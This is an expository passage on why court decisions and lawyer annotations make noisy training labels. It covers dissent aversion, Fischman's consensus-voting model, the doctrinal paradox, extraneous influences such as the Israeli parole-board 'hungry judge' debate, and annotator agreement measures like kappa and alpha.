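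Dissents usually have little influence. Epstein and colleagues studied Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion from three terms between 1963 and 1990. Later Supreme Court opinions cited the majority opinion 7.8 times on average and the dissent 0.24 times. Dissents have a clearer effect on the majority's workload. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was none. Hard cases might produce both long opinions and dissents, but the difference stayed about the same after adjustments for the type of case, the court's caseload and whether the panel reversed the decision below.

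Epstein and colleagues illustrate how dissent aversion lowers the dissent rate with a court of five Republican and seven Democratic appointees who sit in random panels of three. Republican appointees favor the conservative outcome in 70 percent of cases and Democratic appointees in 30 percent. Epstein and colleagues assume that judges from different parties disagree in 40 percent of cases, the minimum those rates allow, and that judges from the same party always agree. About 80 percent of panels have members from both parties, so the judges disagree in 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent, of all cases. If an outvoted judge dissents only a quarter of the time, the court publishes a dissent in 8 percent of cases.

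That is close to the actual rate for published opinions, but the inputs are invented, and other inputs would fit too. Epstein and colleagues also give a formula for a panel of $n$ judges who each independently favor the appellant with probability $p$ and publish a disagreement with probability $d$. The probability of at least one dissent is

$$P_d = d\,[1 - p^n - (1-p)^n].$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and the judges always publish their disagreements, the dissent rate is 63 percent with three judges and 96 percent with nine. The actual dissent rate is about 60 percent in the Supreme Court and 8 percent in published appeals decisions, so the Supreme Court's larger bench explains only a small part of the gap. Epstein and colleagues consider the rest of the gap powerful evidence that appeals judges are more averse to dissent than Supreme Court justices.

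Easier cases in the appeals courts could also explain the gap. With $p$ at 0.97 for three appeals judges and 0.9 for nine justices, the formula gives dissent rates of 9 and 61 percent even if nobody suppresses a dissent. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, often because lower courts have disagreed, so such a difference in difficulty is plausible.

Comparisons among the courts of appeals are more informative because these courts do similar work. Dissents were rarer in circuits with heavier caseloads and in circuits with fewer judges, where the same colleagues sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. Dissents were more common in circuits whose judges differed more ideologically. Busy circuits might also hear more routine appeals, which would lower their dissent rates even without dissent aversion, but that would not readily explain why dissents were rarer in circuits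 with fewer judges.

### The change in the 1940s

Judges also share a sense of when dissent is acceptable, and this norm can change. For most of its earlier history, the Supreme Court published dissents in a small minority of its cases. By the late 1940s, it did so in most of them.

Many scholars attribute the rise in dissent on the Supreme Court to Harlan Fiske Stone, who became Chief Justice in 1941. He had often dissented himself and did little to discourage others. Harder cases may also have contributed, because Congress gave the Court much more control over which appeals it heard in 1925, and the justices could then turn away easy ones. But the steepest rise came more than a decade after that change.

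But the Court's membership also changed in those years. President Roosevelt appointed eight new justices between 1937 and 1943, and they disagreed sharply about civil liberties. The justices may have had more to disagree about as well as more freedom to say so. Personal hostility is a weaker explanation. Epstein and colleagues note that the justices got along very badly in the 1940s, but that over the Court's history the dissent rate does not appear to track how well the justices got along.

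Private votes show suppressed disagreement more directly. The justices first vote in a closed conference and can change their minds until the Court publishes its decision. Epstein and colleagues cite a study by Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, who found that at least one justice switched sides in 36.6 percent of cases in the 1969 to 1985 terms. Most switches were toward the majority. Justice White moved to the majority in 22.5 percent of cases when he had first voted with the minority, but joined the dissenters in 3.3 percent when he had first voted with the majority. The published votes contain less disagreement than the first votes, even on a court where dissent is normal.

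### Fischman's model of consensus voting

The courts of appeals rarely reveal their judges' first votes. In *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, Fischman (2007) used the final votes in 1,892 asylum appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 1992 and 2000 to estimate how often the judges had disagreed at first. The panels were unanimous in 95 percent of these appeals.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the judges' individual records. Most of them voted for the applicant in between 5 and 30 percent of their cases, and a computer assigned the cases at random. If judges from opposite ends of that range sat together and neither influenced the other, they would vote differently in at least 25 percent of their shared cases.

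In Fischman's model, each judge has a position $a_i$ on a line, with higher values meaning more sympathy for applicants, and each case has a threshold $t$. The judge prefers to grant the claim if $a_i > t$. Voting against her preference lowers her utility by $|a_i - t|$, so she loses little by giving way in a case she finds close. Dissenting lowers her utility by $c_d$ and that of each judge in the majority by $c_m$. For the asylum cases, Fischman estimated $c_d$ at 1.71 and $c_m$ at 1.36. Both are large compared with the distance of 0.85 between the typical Democratic and Republican appointees.

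Suppose one judge favors granting a claim and is 1 unit above the threshold, while her two colleagues are 2 units below it. She would lose 1 by giving way and 1.71 by dissenting, so she joins them and the panel unanimously denies the claim. If she is 2 units above and they are only 1 unit below, she would rather dissent than give way, and they would rather give way than face a dissent. The panel then unanimously grants a claim that two of its three members would have denied. She publishes a dissent only when she is 2 units above the threshold and they are 2 units below it.

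Fischman estimated that the judges had initially agreed in only about 49 percent of the asylum cases and that about 20 percent of all votes changed during deliberation. When judges compromised, they settled on the minority's position about a third of the time. The results were similar in a second data set of 977 published sex discrimination decisions, where 93 percent of the decisions were unanimous but the judges had initially agreed in about 57 percent.

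Fischman also used the model to estimate how individual judges would have voted if each had decided alone. Judge Reinhardt voted for asylum in 62 percent of his cases but would have done so in an estimated 92 percent. Judge Wallace voted for it in 4 percent and would have done so in an estimated 1 percent. A developer who relied on their actual votes would have underestimated how far apart they were.

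Fischman's *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (2011), the published version of the study, reports that the consensus model fits the asylum data substantially better than a model in which every judge votes sincerely. The amount of hidden disagreement is still an inference. In the 2007 estimates, Fischman found little sign that the unrecorded strengths of an asylum claim moved all the judges in the same direction. If the model missed such an effect, the judges probably agreed at the outset more often than 49 percent of the time.

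A changed vote may also reflect persuasion rather than compromise. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, distinguish judgments from preferences. Two people who prefer different foods have no reason to reconsider, but if they disagree about which food is healthier, at least one of them is wrong and both have a reason to think again. A judge who reconsiders for this reason may cast a better-informed vote. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, modeled deliberation in U.S. appeals courts as an exchange of information and found that it could be beneficial under some of the assumptions that fit the data. Final votes are therefore less independent than first votes would have been, but not necessarily worse as labels.

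### The effective number of votes

Fischman (2015) reanalyzed 11 studies of panel voting along with three new data sets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much less information dependent votes carry than independent ones. If $n$ votes each have variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

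$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Three judges whose votes have a correlation of r = 0.8 amount to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges with the same correlation would amount to about 1.23 independent votes.

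The correlation has to exclude agreement that comes from the case itself. Three judges who all grant an overwhelming claim may have reached that view separately. The effective number falls when judges tend to vote together on claims that would divide their colleagues. Fischman's 40 points measure the influence of one vote on another, so they are not a value of $r$, and the 0.8 is only an illustration.

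In a hypothetical court, 60 percent of the judges would grant the claim of the man with the leaflets. Three randomly chosen judges who voted independently would be unanimous only 28 percent of the time. If the outvoted judge always joined the majority, about 65 percent of panels would record three votes for a grant and 35 percent three votes for a denial. Every panel's soft label would then be 1 or 0, even though the judges are split 60 to 40. Comparing many panels on similar claims could still give a rough estimate of the 60 percent, but the votes within any one panel could not.

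Votes can also be correlated when nobody confers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99 percent of the time. Human judges may also share mistaken beliefs, in addition to any pressure to agree.

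### The doctrinal paradox

Even when judges vote independently and sincerely, the court's vote on the outcome can conflict with the judges' views on the issues. Kornhauser and Sager argue that a court can be incoherent as a group even if each judge is coherent. They later named one example of this the doctrinal paradox.

Suppose a bakery sues a supplier for delivering an oven nine weeks after the two exchanged emails. The bakery wins only if the emails formed a contract and the supplier breached it by taking longer than a "reasonable time" to deliver.

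| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to her own findings. A majority finds that there was a contract, and a majority finds that the supplier breached it. Together, these findings would make him liable, but a majority also finds that he isn't. Courts usually vote on the outcome, so the bakery loses.

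A developer who labels the case by its outcome would record "not liable". A developer who labels each issue by majority vote and then applies the rule would record "liable". If a data set contains both kinds of label, it will seem to include a case in which a supplier broke a valid contract and owed nothing. Soft labels reduce this conflict but do not remove it. Two thirds of the judges found a contract and two thirds found a breach, so a model that treats the issues as independent would estimate the probability of liability at 4/9, although only 1/3 of the judges voted for it. Recording each judge's combination of findings avoids the problem.

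*Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court* (Hitt, 2019) examines such cases from 1946 to 2010, including *Tidewater* (1949). The question in *Tidewater* was whether Congress could let residents of Washington, D.C., bring lawsuits in federal court that the Constitution describes as suits between citizens of different states. Three justices said that Congress could do so even though the District is not a state. Two rejected that argument but said that the District counts as a state for this purpose. The other four rejected both arguments. The law survived by five votes to four, although six justices had rejected the first argument for it and seven had rejected the second.

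A unanimous outcome can hide the same conflict. Suppose the bakery must also prove that it lost money. Judge A finds no contract, Judge B no breach and Judge C no loss, and each sides with the bakery on the other two issues. The bakery then wins each issue two to one, but all three judges rule against it.

### The meaning of a unanimous label

A unanimous decision establishes the result for the parties and means that no judge published a vote against it. How strongly it suggests that the judges agreed from the start depends on how freely they dissent. If they initially agree in a share $A$ of cases and publish a share $d$ of their disagreements, the probability that a unanimous decision began with agreement is

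$$\frac{A}{A+(1-A)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose that $A$ is one half. If a court's judges publish nine in ten disagreements, 91 percent of its unanimous decisions began with agreement. The figure falls to 53 percent if they publish one in ten, and to 50 percent if they publish none, in which case the absence of a dissent gives no information about whether the judges agreed. Fischman's estimates for the asylum appeals imply that the judges had initially agreed in 49 of every 95 unanimous cases, or about 52 percent. The figure for the sex discrimination cases is about 61 percent.

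A developer might keep only unanimous cases, hoping for clean labels, as Steging and Zbiegień did in one of their schemes. In the Ninth Circuit's asylum appeals, this would remove 5 percent of the cases and leave most of the estimated disagreement in the data. If the data came from several courts, the filter would remove more cases from courts where judges dissent freely, even if judges on the other courts were just as divided.

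Ninety-five percent of the asylum decisions were unanimous, but Fischman concluded that other panels could have decided roughly half of the cases differently. A unanimous label is more informative when many separately chosen panels reach the same result on similar facts, particularly if their members have different leanings.

Judges can vote unanimously for an outcome but disagree on the reasons. Of the 23 decisions that Supreme Court Report lists as unanimous in the 2025–26 term, seven were unanimous only in the judgment. A developer can use the result in those seven cases as a label for who won, but should not attribute the majority's reasoning to every justice who voted for that result.

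## Hunger, mood and other extraneous influences

An extraneous influence is a cause of a ruling that no party could cite as a reason for it. In an asylum case, a lawyer can argue that two phone calls don't justify a fear of persecution, but not that the judge should deny the claim because it is nearly lunchtime. A judge's political leanings are harder to classify, since they often affect rulings through a view of the law that a lawyer could argue in court.

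Most of these influences change from day to day for the same judge, so they belong to occasion noise. They are the clearest candidates for noise in the strict sense, because nobody defends a ruling by saying the judge was tired. Still, a label isn't incorrect just because the ruling had an improper cause or a bad reason.

### The Israeli parole boards

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analyzed 1,112 rulings by two Israeli parole boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. Eight experienced judges made the rulings on 50 days over ten months, with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Most prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their conditions, such as a move to another prison.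 The judge stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which split the day into three sessions.

The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. All eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained after adjustments for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonment and the availability of a rehabilitation program.

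Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then take the easier course and leave the prisoner where he is. Grants did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes and 90 written words, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for refusals. Because every break included a meal, the data couldn't show whether food or rest made the difference.

Almost half of the rulings counted as refusals (48 percent) were postponements, usually for about a month. Of all the rulings, roughly 36 percent were grants, 33 percent were final refusals and 31 percent were postponements. The postponements need their own label, as abandoned asylum claims do.

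Danziger and colleagues also took their findings to support the view that the law is indeterminate. That doesn't follow, because a tired judge may refuse parole that the law required her to grant.

### Case order and lawyers

A comparison of early and late cases is fair only if the cases are alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, reexamined the data, added 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a judge. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session, prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last.

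The order of cases could make grant rates fall during a session and recover after a break, even if judges don't get tired. Suppose a board grants 50 percent of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 20 percent of the others. If it always hears the prisoners with lawyers first, its grant rate will fall from 50 to 20 percent in every session and return to 50 percent after every break.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for legal representation. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) wrote that they didn't report whether the decline was still as large, and he doubted that it was.

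### Glöckner's simulation

Glöckner then showed that a decline could appear even with a random case order and a judge who never tires. His simulated judge decides every case correctly but has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case would take her past the limit, she takes her break first and hears that case afterward. She only needs to know roughly how long the case will take, which she might guess from the amount of paper in the file, and doesn't need to know how it will end.

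Because grants take longer than refusals, this habit sorts the cases. With 15 minutes left, she can start almost any case, and about 36 percent of those cases will be grants, as in the whole sample. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the cases she would grant still fit, compared with 46 percent of those she would refuse. Among the cases that fit, the share of grants is

$$\frac{0.36\times 0.12}{0.36\times 0.12+0.64\times 0.46}\approx 0.13.$$

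The judge starts the next session with the long cases she put off, which raises the grant rate at the start of that session above 36 percent. The simulated curve had much the same shape and size as the real one.

Danziger and colleagues also left the last 5 percent of cases in each session out of their graph, because few sessions lasted that long. Glöckner found that this exaggerates the decline. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues report that the drop is about 45 points instead of 65 when only the first 80 percent of cases are included.

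The simulation shows only what could have happened. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, which would make planning difficult. When Glöckner assumed no foresight, the decline appeared only if he both left out the last cases and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly, and it was then only about 15 points.

There are other reasons to doubt that the effect was as large as first reported. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is a 35-fold change in the odds. Glöckner contrasts this with an experiment on mental depletion in 23 laboratories, which found an effect close to zero among 2,142 participants. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, also considers the effect implausibly large. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 board members, 15 said that a case's position in the sequence made no difference. They might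 have missed a modest decline, but they are unlikely to have missed a fall to near zero several times a day.

### New data from the same boards

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 further parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four authors also wrote the 2011 paper, so this is not an independent replication. The grant rate fell from about 60 percent at the start of a session to about 30 percent for the latest cases, roughly half the decline reported in 2011. After adjustments, each later place in the session reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

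These data allow a rough check on the argument about lawyers. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, other things being equal, and the first three cases of a session were 17 points more likely to involve a lawyer. These figures imply that lawyers account for only about 3 points of the difference in parole rates between the first three cases and the rest.

The evidence for Glöckner's explanation is also weak. If judges saved long cases for after the break, sessions should begin with longer cases, but Meier and colleagues found no clear relation between a case's position in the session and its length. The decline shrank when they left out the first three or the last three cases, but it didn't disappear.

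It is still unclear how the boards ordered their cases. Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. Meier and colleagues, citing officials, wrote that the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. In their data, early and late cases were balanced on 11 of 12 recorded characteristics, all except legal representation.

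Prisoners heard later were also more likely to return to prison, by about 0.9 points per place. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment made them more likely to reoffend. But the same result would appear if the boards had noticed that later prisoners were worse risks in ways the files didn't record. Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the effect on parole. A modest decline over a session therefore seems likely, but the fall to nearly zero probably came largely from how the cases were selected and plotted.

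### Preceding decisions

A gambler who has seen three heads in a row may think tails is more likely next, although the odds have not changed. A judge who has granted three claims in a row may similarly expect the fourth to be weak. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) looked for this mistake among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. It found negative autocorrelation, meaning that after a decision in one direction, the next was less likely to go the same way.

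The effect was stronger after longer streaks and when successive cases were similar or close in time. It was also stronger among less experienced decision-makers and among those who were neither very strict nor very lenient. Chen and colleagues consider explanations based on quotas or a wish to treat all parties fairly less consistent with the evidence. They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an average claim looks weak because the judge has just heard a very strong one.

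Danziger and colleagues found that parole judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, perhaps because similar cases arrived together. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant claims they heard earlier in the day, whereas the parole judges were more likely to grant earlier requests. A developer therefore can't estimate an order effect in one court and use it to correct the labels from another.

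### Temperature, football results and fasting

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that U.S. immigration judges were harsher on hot days. They used 207,000 decisions from 2000 to 2004 and adjusted for the judge, the place and the time of year. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Temperature and judicial decisions* (2019), a day 10°F warmer had 6.55 percent fewer favorable decisions. If judges granted 20 percent of claims on a cool day, they would grant 18.7 percent on the warmer one.

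This result has not held up well. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, traced it to coding and data errors and to the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the sample to cover 1990–2019, the estimate changed sign. Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, acknowledged errors but reported that their main estimates remained significant and about the same size.

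Even if the corrected figures are right for 2000 to 2004, it is hard to see why heat would affect judges in those years but not over three decades. Spamann also found no effect on federal criminal sentences. Evans and Siminski (2021) applied similar models to 2.8 million criminal cases in the Australian state of New South Wales, and most of their estimates were close to zero, with narrow margins of error.

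*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compared sentences given by Louisiana juvenile courts in the weeks after Louisiana State University football games. Judges gave longer sentences after losses that bettors and fans would not have expected. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The working paper covered about 8,200 sentences by 207 judges, according to Above the Law's *Football is a matter of life and limb in the South* (2016). ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* gives the average term, including probation, as 513 days and the increase after an unexpected loss as about 35 days, or 7 percent.

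Upset losses make a good natural experiment because their timing has nothing to do with which juveniles are due for sentencing. But a college team plays only about a dozen games a season and loses few of them unexpectedly. The estimate therefore depends on a small number of weeks, however many sentences the data contain, and anything else that happened in those weeks could distort it.

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, found that fasting made judges more lenient. If hunger explains the Israeli results, fasting should have made them harsher. The study covered about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over half a century. The length of the daily fast varies with the court's latitude and the season in which Ramadan falls, so they could compare longer fasts with shorter ones. In Daily Sabah's *Judges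 fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, Mehmood said Muslim judges' acquittals rose by around 40 percent during Ramadan. Each additional hour of fasting made acquittal 10 percent more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such increase.

Mehmood suggested in *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023) that the cause might be the idea of clemency in the ritual, so the study doesn't isolate hunger. The judges he spoke to agreed that they were "too lenient" during the month. Yet Mehmood and colleagues report that the fast lowered the judges' appeal and reversal rates and did not increase reoffending. Fewer appeals might follow from more acquittals, if convicted defendants appeal more often than prosecutors do. The fall in reversals is a better sign that the extra acquittals were sound. If they were, fasting made the labels more accurate, even though no lawyer could cite it.

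### Comparison with differences between judges

These influences can be compared with differences between judges by asking how often the result would change if a court reran a case with only one circumstance different. Fischman's estimate implies that choosing another judge at random would change at least 28.8 percent of the results in Chinese asylum claims in New York.

The same kind of minimum can be calculated for a case's place in the session. With ten cases per session, two randomly chosen places are 3.3 apart on average. If the grant rate falls by 1.4 points per place, moving a case to a random place would change at least 4.6 percent of rulings. If the rate instead fell evenly from 65 percent to zero over the ten places, as the original graph suggests, the minimum would be about 24 percent. A case's place therefore matters nearly as much as the judge under the larger estimate, but only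 about a sixth as much under the smaller one.

Ramadan has a large effect on cases heard during it, but it covers only about a twelfth of the year. Suppose that Muslim judges acquit 20 percent of defendants in other months and 28 percent during Ramadan. The chance that exactly one of two random hearing dates falls in Ramadan is about 15 percent, so changing the date would alter at least 1.2 percent of verdicts. The 7 percent increase after a football upset applies in even fewer weeks. Differences between judges apply all year, and federal judges' average sentences typically differed by 17 percent before the guidelines and 11 percent after them.

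These figures come from different courts and bodies of law, so the ratios are only approximate. They also cover only influences that researchers have thought to measure. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats the combined effect of unobserved influences as an open question. Court records don't show whether a judge had a headache or an argument at home, so total occasion noise could be much larger than the measured effects. Among the sources that researchers can measure, however, the judge's identity affects the labels far more than lunch, weather or sport.

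### When the influences average out

A model that isn't given the time since the judge's last break learns an average over fresh and tired judges, just as a model that isn't given the circuit averages over two rules. If the timing of hearings is unrelated to the facts, claims of every kind get the same mixture of fresh and tired judges. Suppose a board grants 60 percent of similar requests when fresh and 40 percent when tired, and half of all hearings fall in each condition. Over many cases, the model will learn a grant rate of 50 percent. Individual labels still vary with the judge's condition, but that variation doesn't favor one type of prisoner over another.

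The influence doesn't cancel out if some types of case are usually heard at particular times. Suppose 80 percent of prisoners from Prison A appear before a fresh board and 80 percent from Prison B appear before a tired one. The model will learn a 56 percent chance of parole for Prison A and 44 percent for Prison B, although the prisoners are equally deserving. More data from the same schedule would only increase the model's confidence in this false difference. The same problem arises if a court hears applicants without lawyers last.

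Mood can also distort the labels even when its timing is random. In the football study, upset losses lengthened sentences but unexpected wins didn't shorten them, which leaves a small overall increase. That increase fell on Black defendants, so a model trained on the sentences could learn a racial difference caused by the judges' disappointment.

Averaging out these influences depends more on the number of separate occasions than on the number of rulings. A thousand rulings from one week after an upset share the same influence, so averaging them does little to cancel it. For an unusual set of facts, such as the leaflets and the two phone calls, there may be only one decision and therefore nothing to average it with.

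A developer who knows the time and order of the hearings can hold both fixed for every prediction, as with a judge's general severity. This would remove the false difference between the two prisons, but the developer would still not know whether the board should grant 60 percent of the requests or 40.

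## Agreement among lawyers who annotate legal texts

Many labels in legal data sets come from lawyers and law students recruited as annotators, not from judges. Depending on the project, they may mark every duty in a statute or decide whether a tweet breaks a hate-speech law. Researchers can collect several separate labels for the same item, and sometimes two from the same person at different times.

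### Agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two experts in French civil law separately judged whether a passage from a court decision applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. The table shows their answers for 1,015 passage-article pairs.

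| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First expert: no | 256 | 251 |

They agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6 percent, but some of that agreement could be luck. The first expert said yes to 50.0 percent of the pairs and the second to 67.1 percent. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 33.6 percent and no to 16.4 percent, so they would have agreed on 50 percent. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining distance to full agreement they covered:

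$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.666 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.33,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A widely used scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect", though these names are only conventions. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more annotators.

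Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the labels and reassigned them at random. The French experts disagreed on 33.4 percent of the pairs. Of their pooled answers, 58.6 percent were yes, which gives an expected disagreement of 2 × 0.586 × 0.414, or 48.5 percent, and an alpha of about 0.31. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.80 as reliable and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. Alpha also works when some items have more labels than others.

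When the labels are scores, alpha can penalize large differences more than small ones. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated how well each description of an AI system complied with the EU's AI Act, with an alpha of 0.651. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5, so its average of 3.7 matched none of the experts' scores.

Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. The French experts also labeled 100 pairs that an AI model had rejected. The first expert rejected all 100 and the second rejected 98. They agreed on 98 percent of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance is also 98 percent, so kappa is zero. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) recommends Gwet's AC1 when labels are this unbalanced. The AC1 formula uses a low value for chance agreement when one label dominates, and here AC1 is 0.98. A published kappa is therefore hard to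 interpret without the percentage agreement and the frequency of each label.

High agreement doesn't make labels correct. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three AI models classified passages from privacy policies with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. In an earlier project on such policies, the kappa for three law students ranged from 0.49 to 0.91, depending on the topic. According to the paper, the models' agreement is not a consensus of experts, because the models probably share training data and may share weaknesses.

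### Braun's review of legal data sets

In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2024) reviewed how the creators of legal data sets deal with conflicting annotations. They had removed every trace of disagreement from all the data sets he analyzed. They often published little about how they got from the first annotations to the final labels, so readers could not judge how reliable the process was.

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) reports that Braun examined 29 publications and found average agreement scores of 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for alpha. These averages may overstate agreement because they can include only projects that published a score, and *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) notes that many do not.

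Some projects cannot report disagreement because only one person annotated each text. Van Dijck and colleagues list data sets labeled by "an analyst" or "a legal expert". For one set of service agreements, five law students each labeled different sections and a paralegal checked their work. A model trained on such labels may reliably reproduce one person's reading of a text even if other lawyers would read it differently.

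Projects with several annotators usually settle conflicts by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a senior colleague. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the answers of all three of its law-trained annotators, because Zheng and colleagues considered the task partly subjective. The annotators answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each of 220 U.S. Supreme Court opinions. Any two of them agreed 69 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474.

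### Labels for EU legislation

Van Dijck and colleagues had eight third-year law students annotate 200 provisions of EU regulations. After more than ten rounds of training, the students worked in groups of two or three, each with its own tasks. They were then shown where their labels conflicted, but not what the others had written, and could change their own. One of the researchers acted as arbiter and reviewed the remaining conflicts. The students also labeled 20 of the provisions a second time.

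The table gives Cohen's kappa for references, which two students labeled, and alpha for the other tasks. The last column shows the range of kappas between each student's first and second labels.

| What the students marked | First labels | After their own revision | After the arbiter | Same student twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Conditional (if-then) statements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.51 |
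| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | none in the sample |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | about 0 |

The students agreed well on references, which they could recognize by their form. They had more trouble with powers, which the guidelines defined as the ability to impose duties, permissions or prohibitions on others. A provision that "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" can be read as giving states either a duty or a power.

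The arbiter was supposed to correct only labels that broke the guidelines and leave real disagreements alone. Agreement then became nearly perfect in most categories, so van Dijck and colleagues suspected that he had imposed his own reading. The 0.98 agreement on prohibitions is therefore weak evidence that three lawyers working independently would identify the same prohibitions.

The repeated labels offer a rare look at occasion noise. For conditional statements, the three students repeated their own labels only 70, 76 and 46 percent of the time, although they had agreed with each other 91 percent of the time in the first round. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students considered more than one answer justified. That can't be the whole explanation. If each student had chosen at random among answers she found defensible, she would on average have agreed with herself at least as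 often as with her colleagues. Perhaps the students were tired or had forgotten some of their training by the second round, or the 20 provisions were unusually hard. (The score for powers shows little, because the sample contained hardly any and the students' raw consistency was at least 90 percent.)

The scores also depend on what counts as agreement. Van Dijck and colleagues treated two highlighted passages as matching if one contained the other. When they required nearly the same beginning and end, alpha for conditional statements, measured after the arbiter's review, fell from 0.80 to 0.64. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) likewise attributes some disagreement to where a passage begins and ends rather than to its label.

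### Implicit citations in French decisions

A lawyer can find every decision that cites an article of the Civil Code by searching for its number, but this search misses decisions that apply the article without naming it. To study whether software could find those, Floro and colleagues collected 182,155 decisions of French first-instance civil courts. A search model proposed 40,566 pairs of a passage and an article, and OpenAI's o3, a strong AI model, accepted 4,206 of them. The 1,015 pairs in the table above all come from these 4,206, so the "no" cases among them were close enough to a "yes" that o3 had wrongly accepted them.

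This selection affects the rate of disagreement. The experts disagreed on a third of the pairs that o3 had accepted, but on only 2 of the 100 it had rejected. Settlement may have a similar effect on court data by leaving judges with the close cases.

Comparing only how often each expert answered yes would have missed much of this disagreement. Those rates differed by 17 percentage points, about half the share of pairs on which the experts disagreed. The second expert said yes more often, but the first still found 83 implicit citations that the second rejected.

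A third expert resolved the 339 disputes and answered no in 314 of them, or 92.6 percent. Floro and colleagues report that the third expert sided with the first in 73.5 percent of the disputes. These figures imply that the third expert also rejected 74 of the 83 citations that only the first had found, and so was stricter than both. If a passage is taken to apply an article only when both of the first two experts said so, 990 of the 1,015 final labels stay the same. An adjudicator who shared the second expert's leanings would have produced very different final labels from the same answers.

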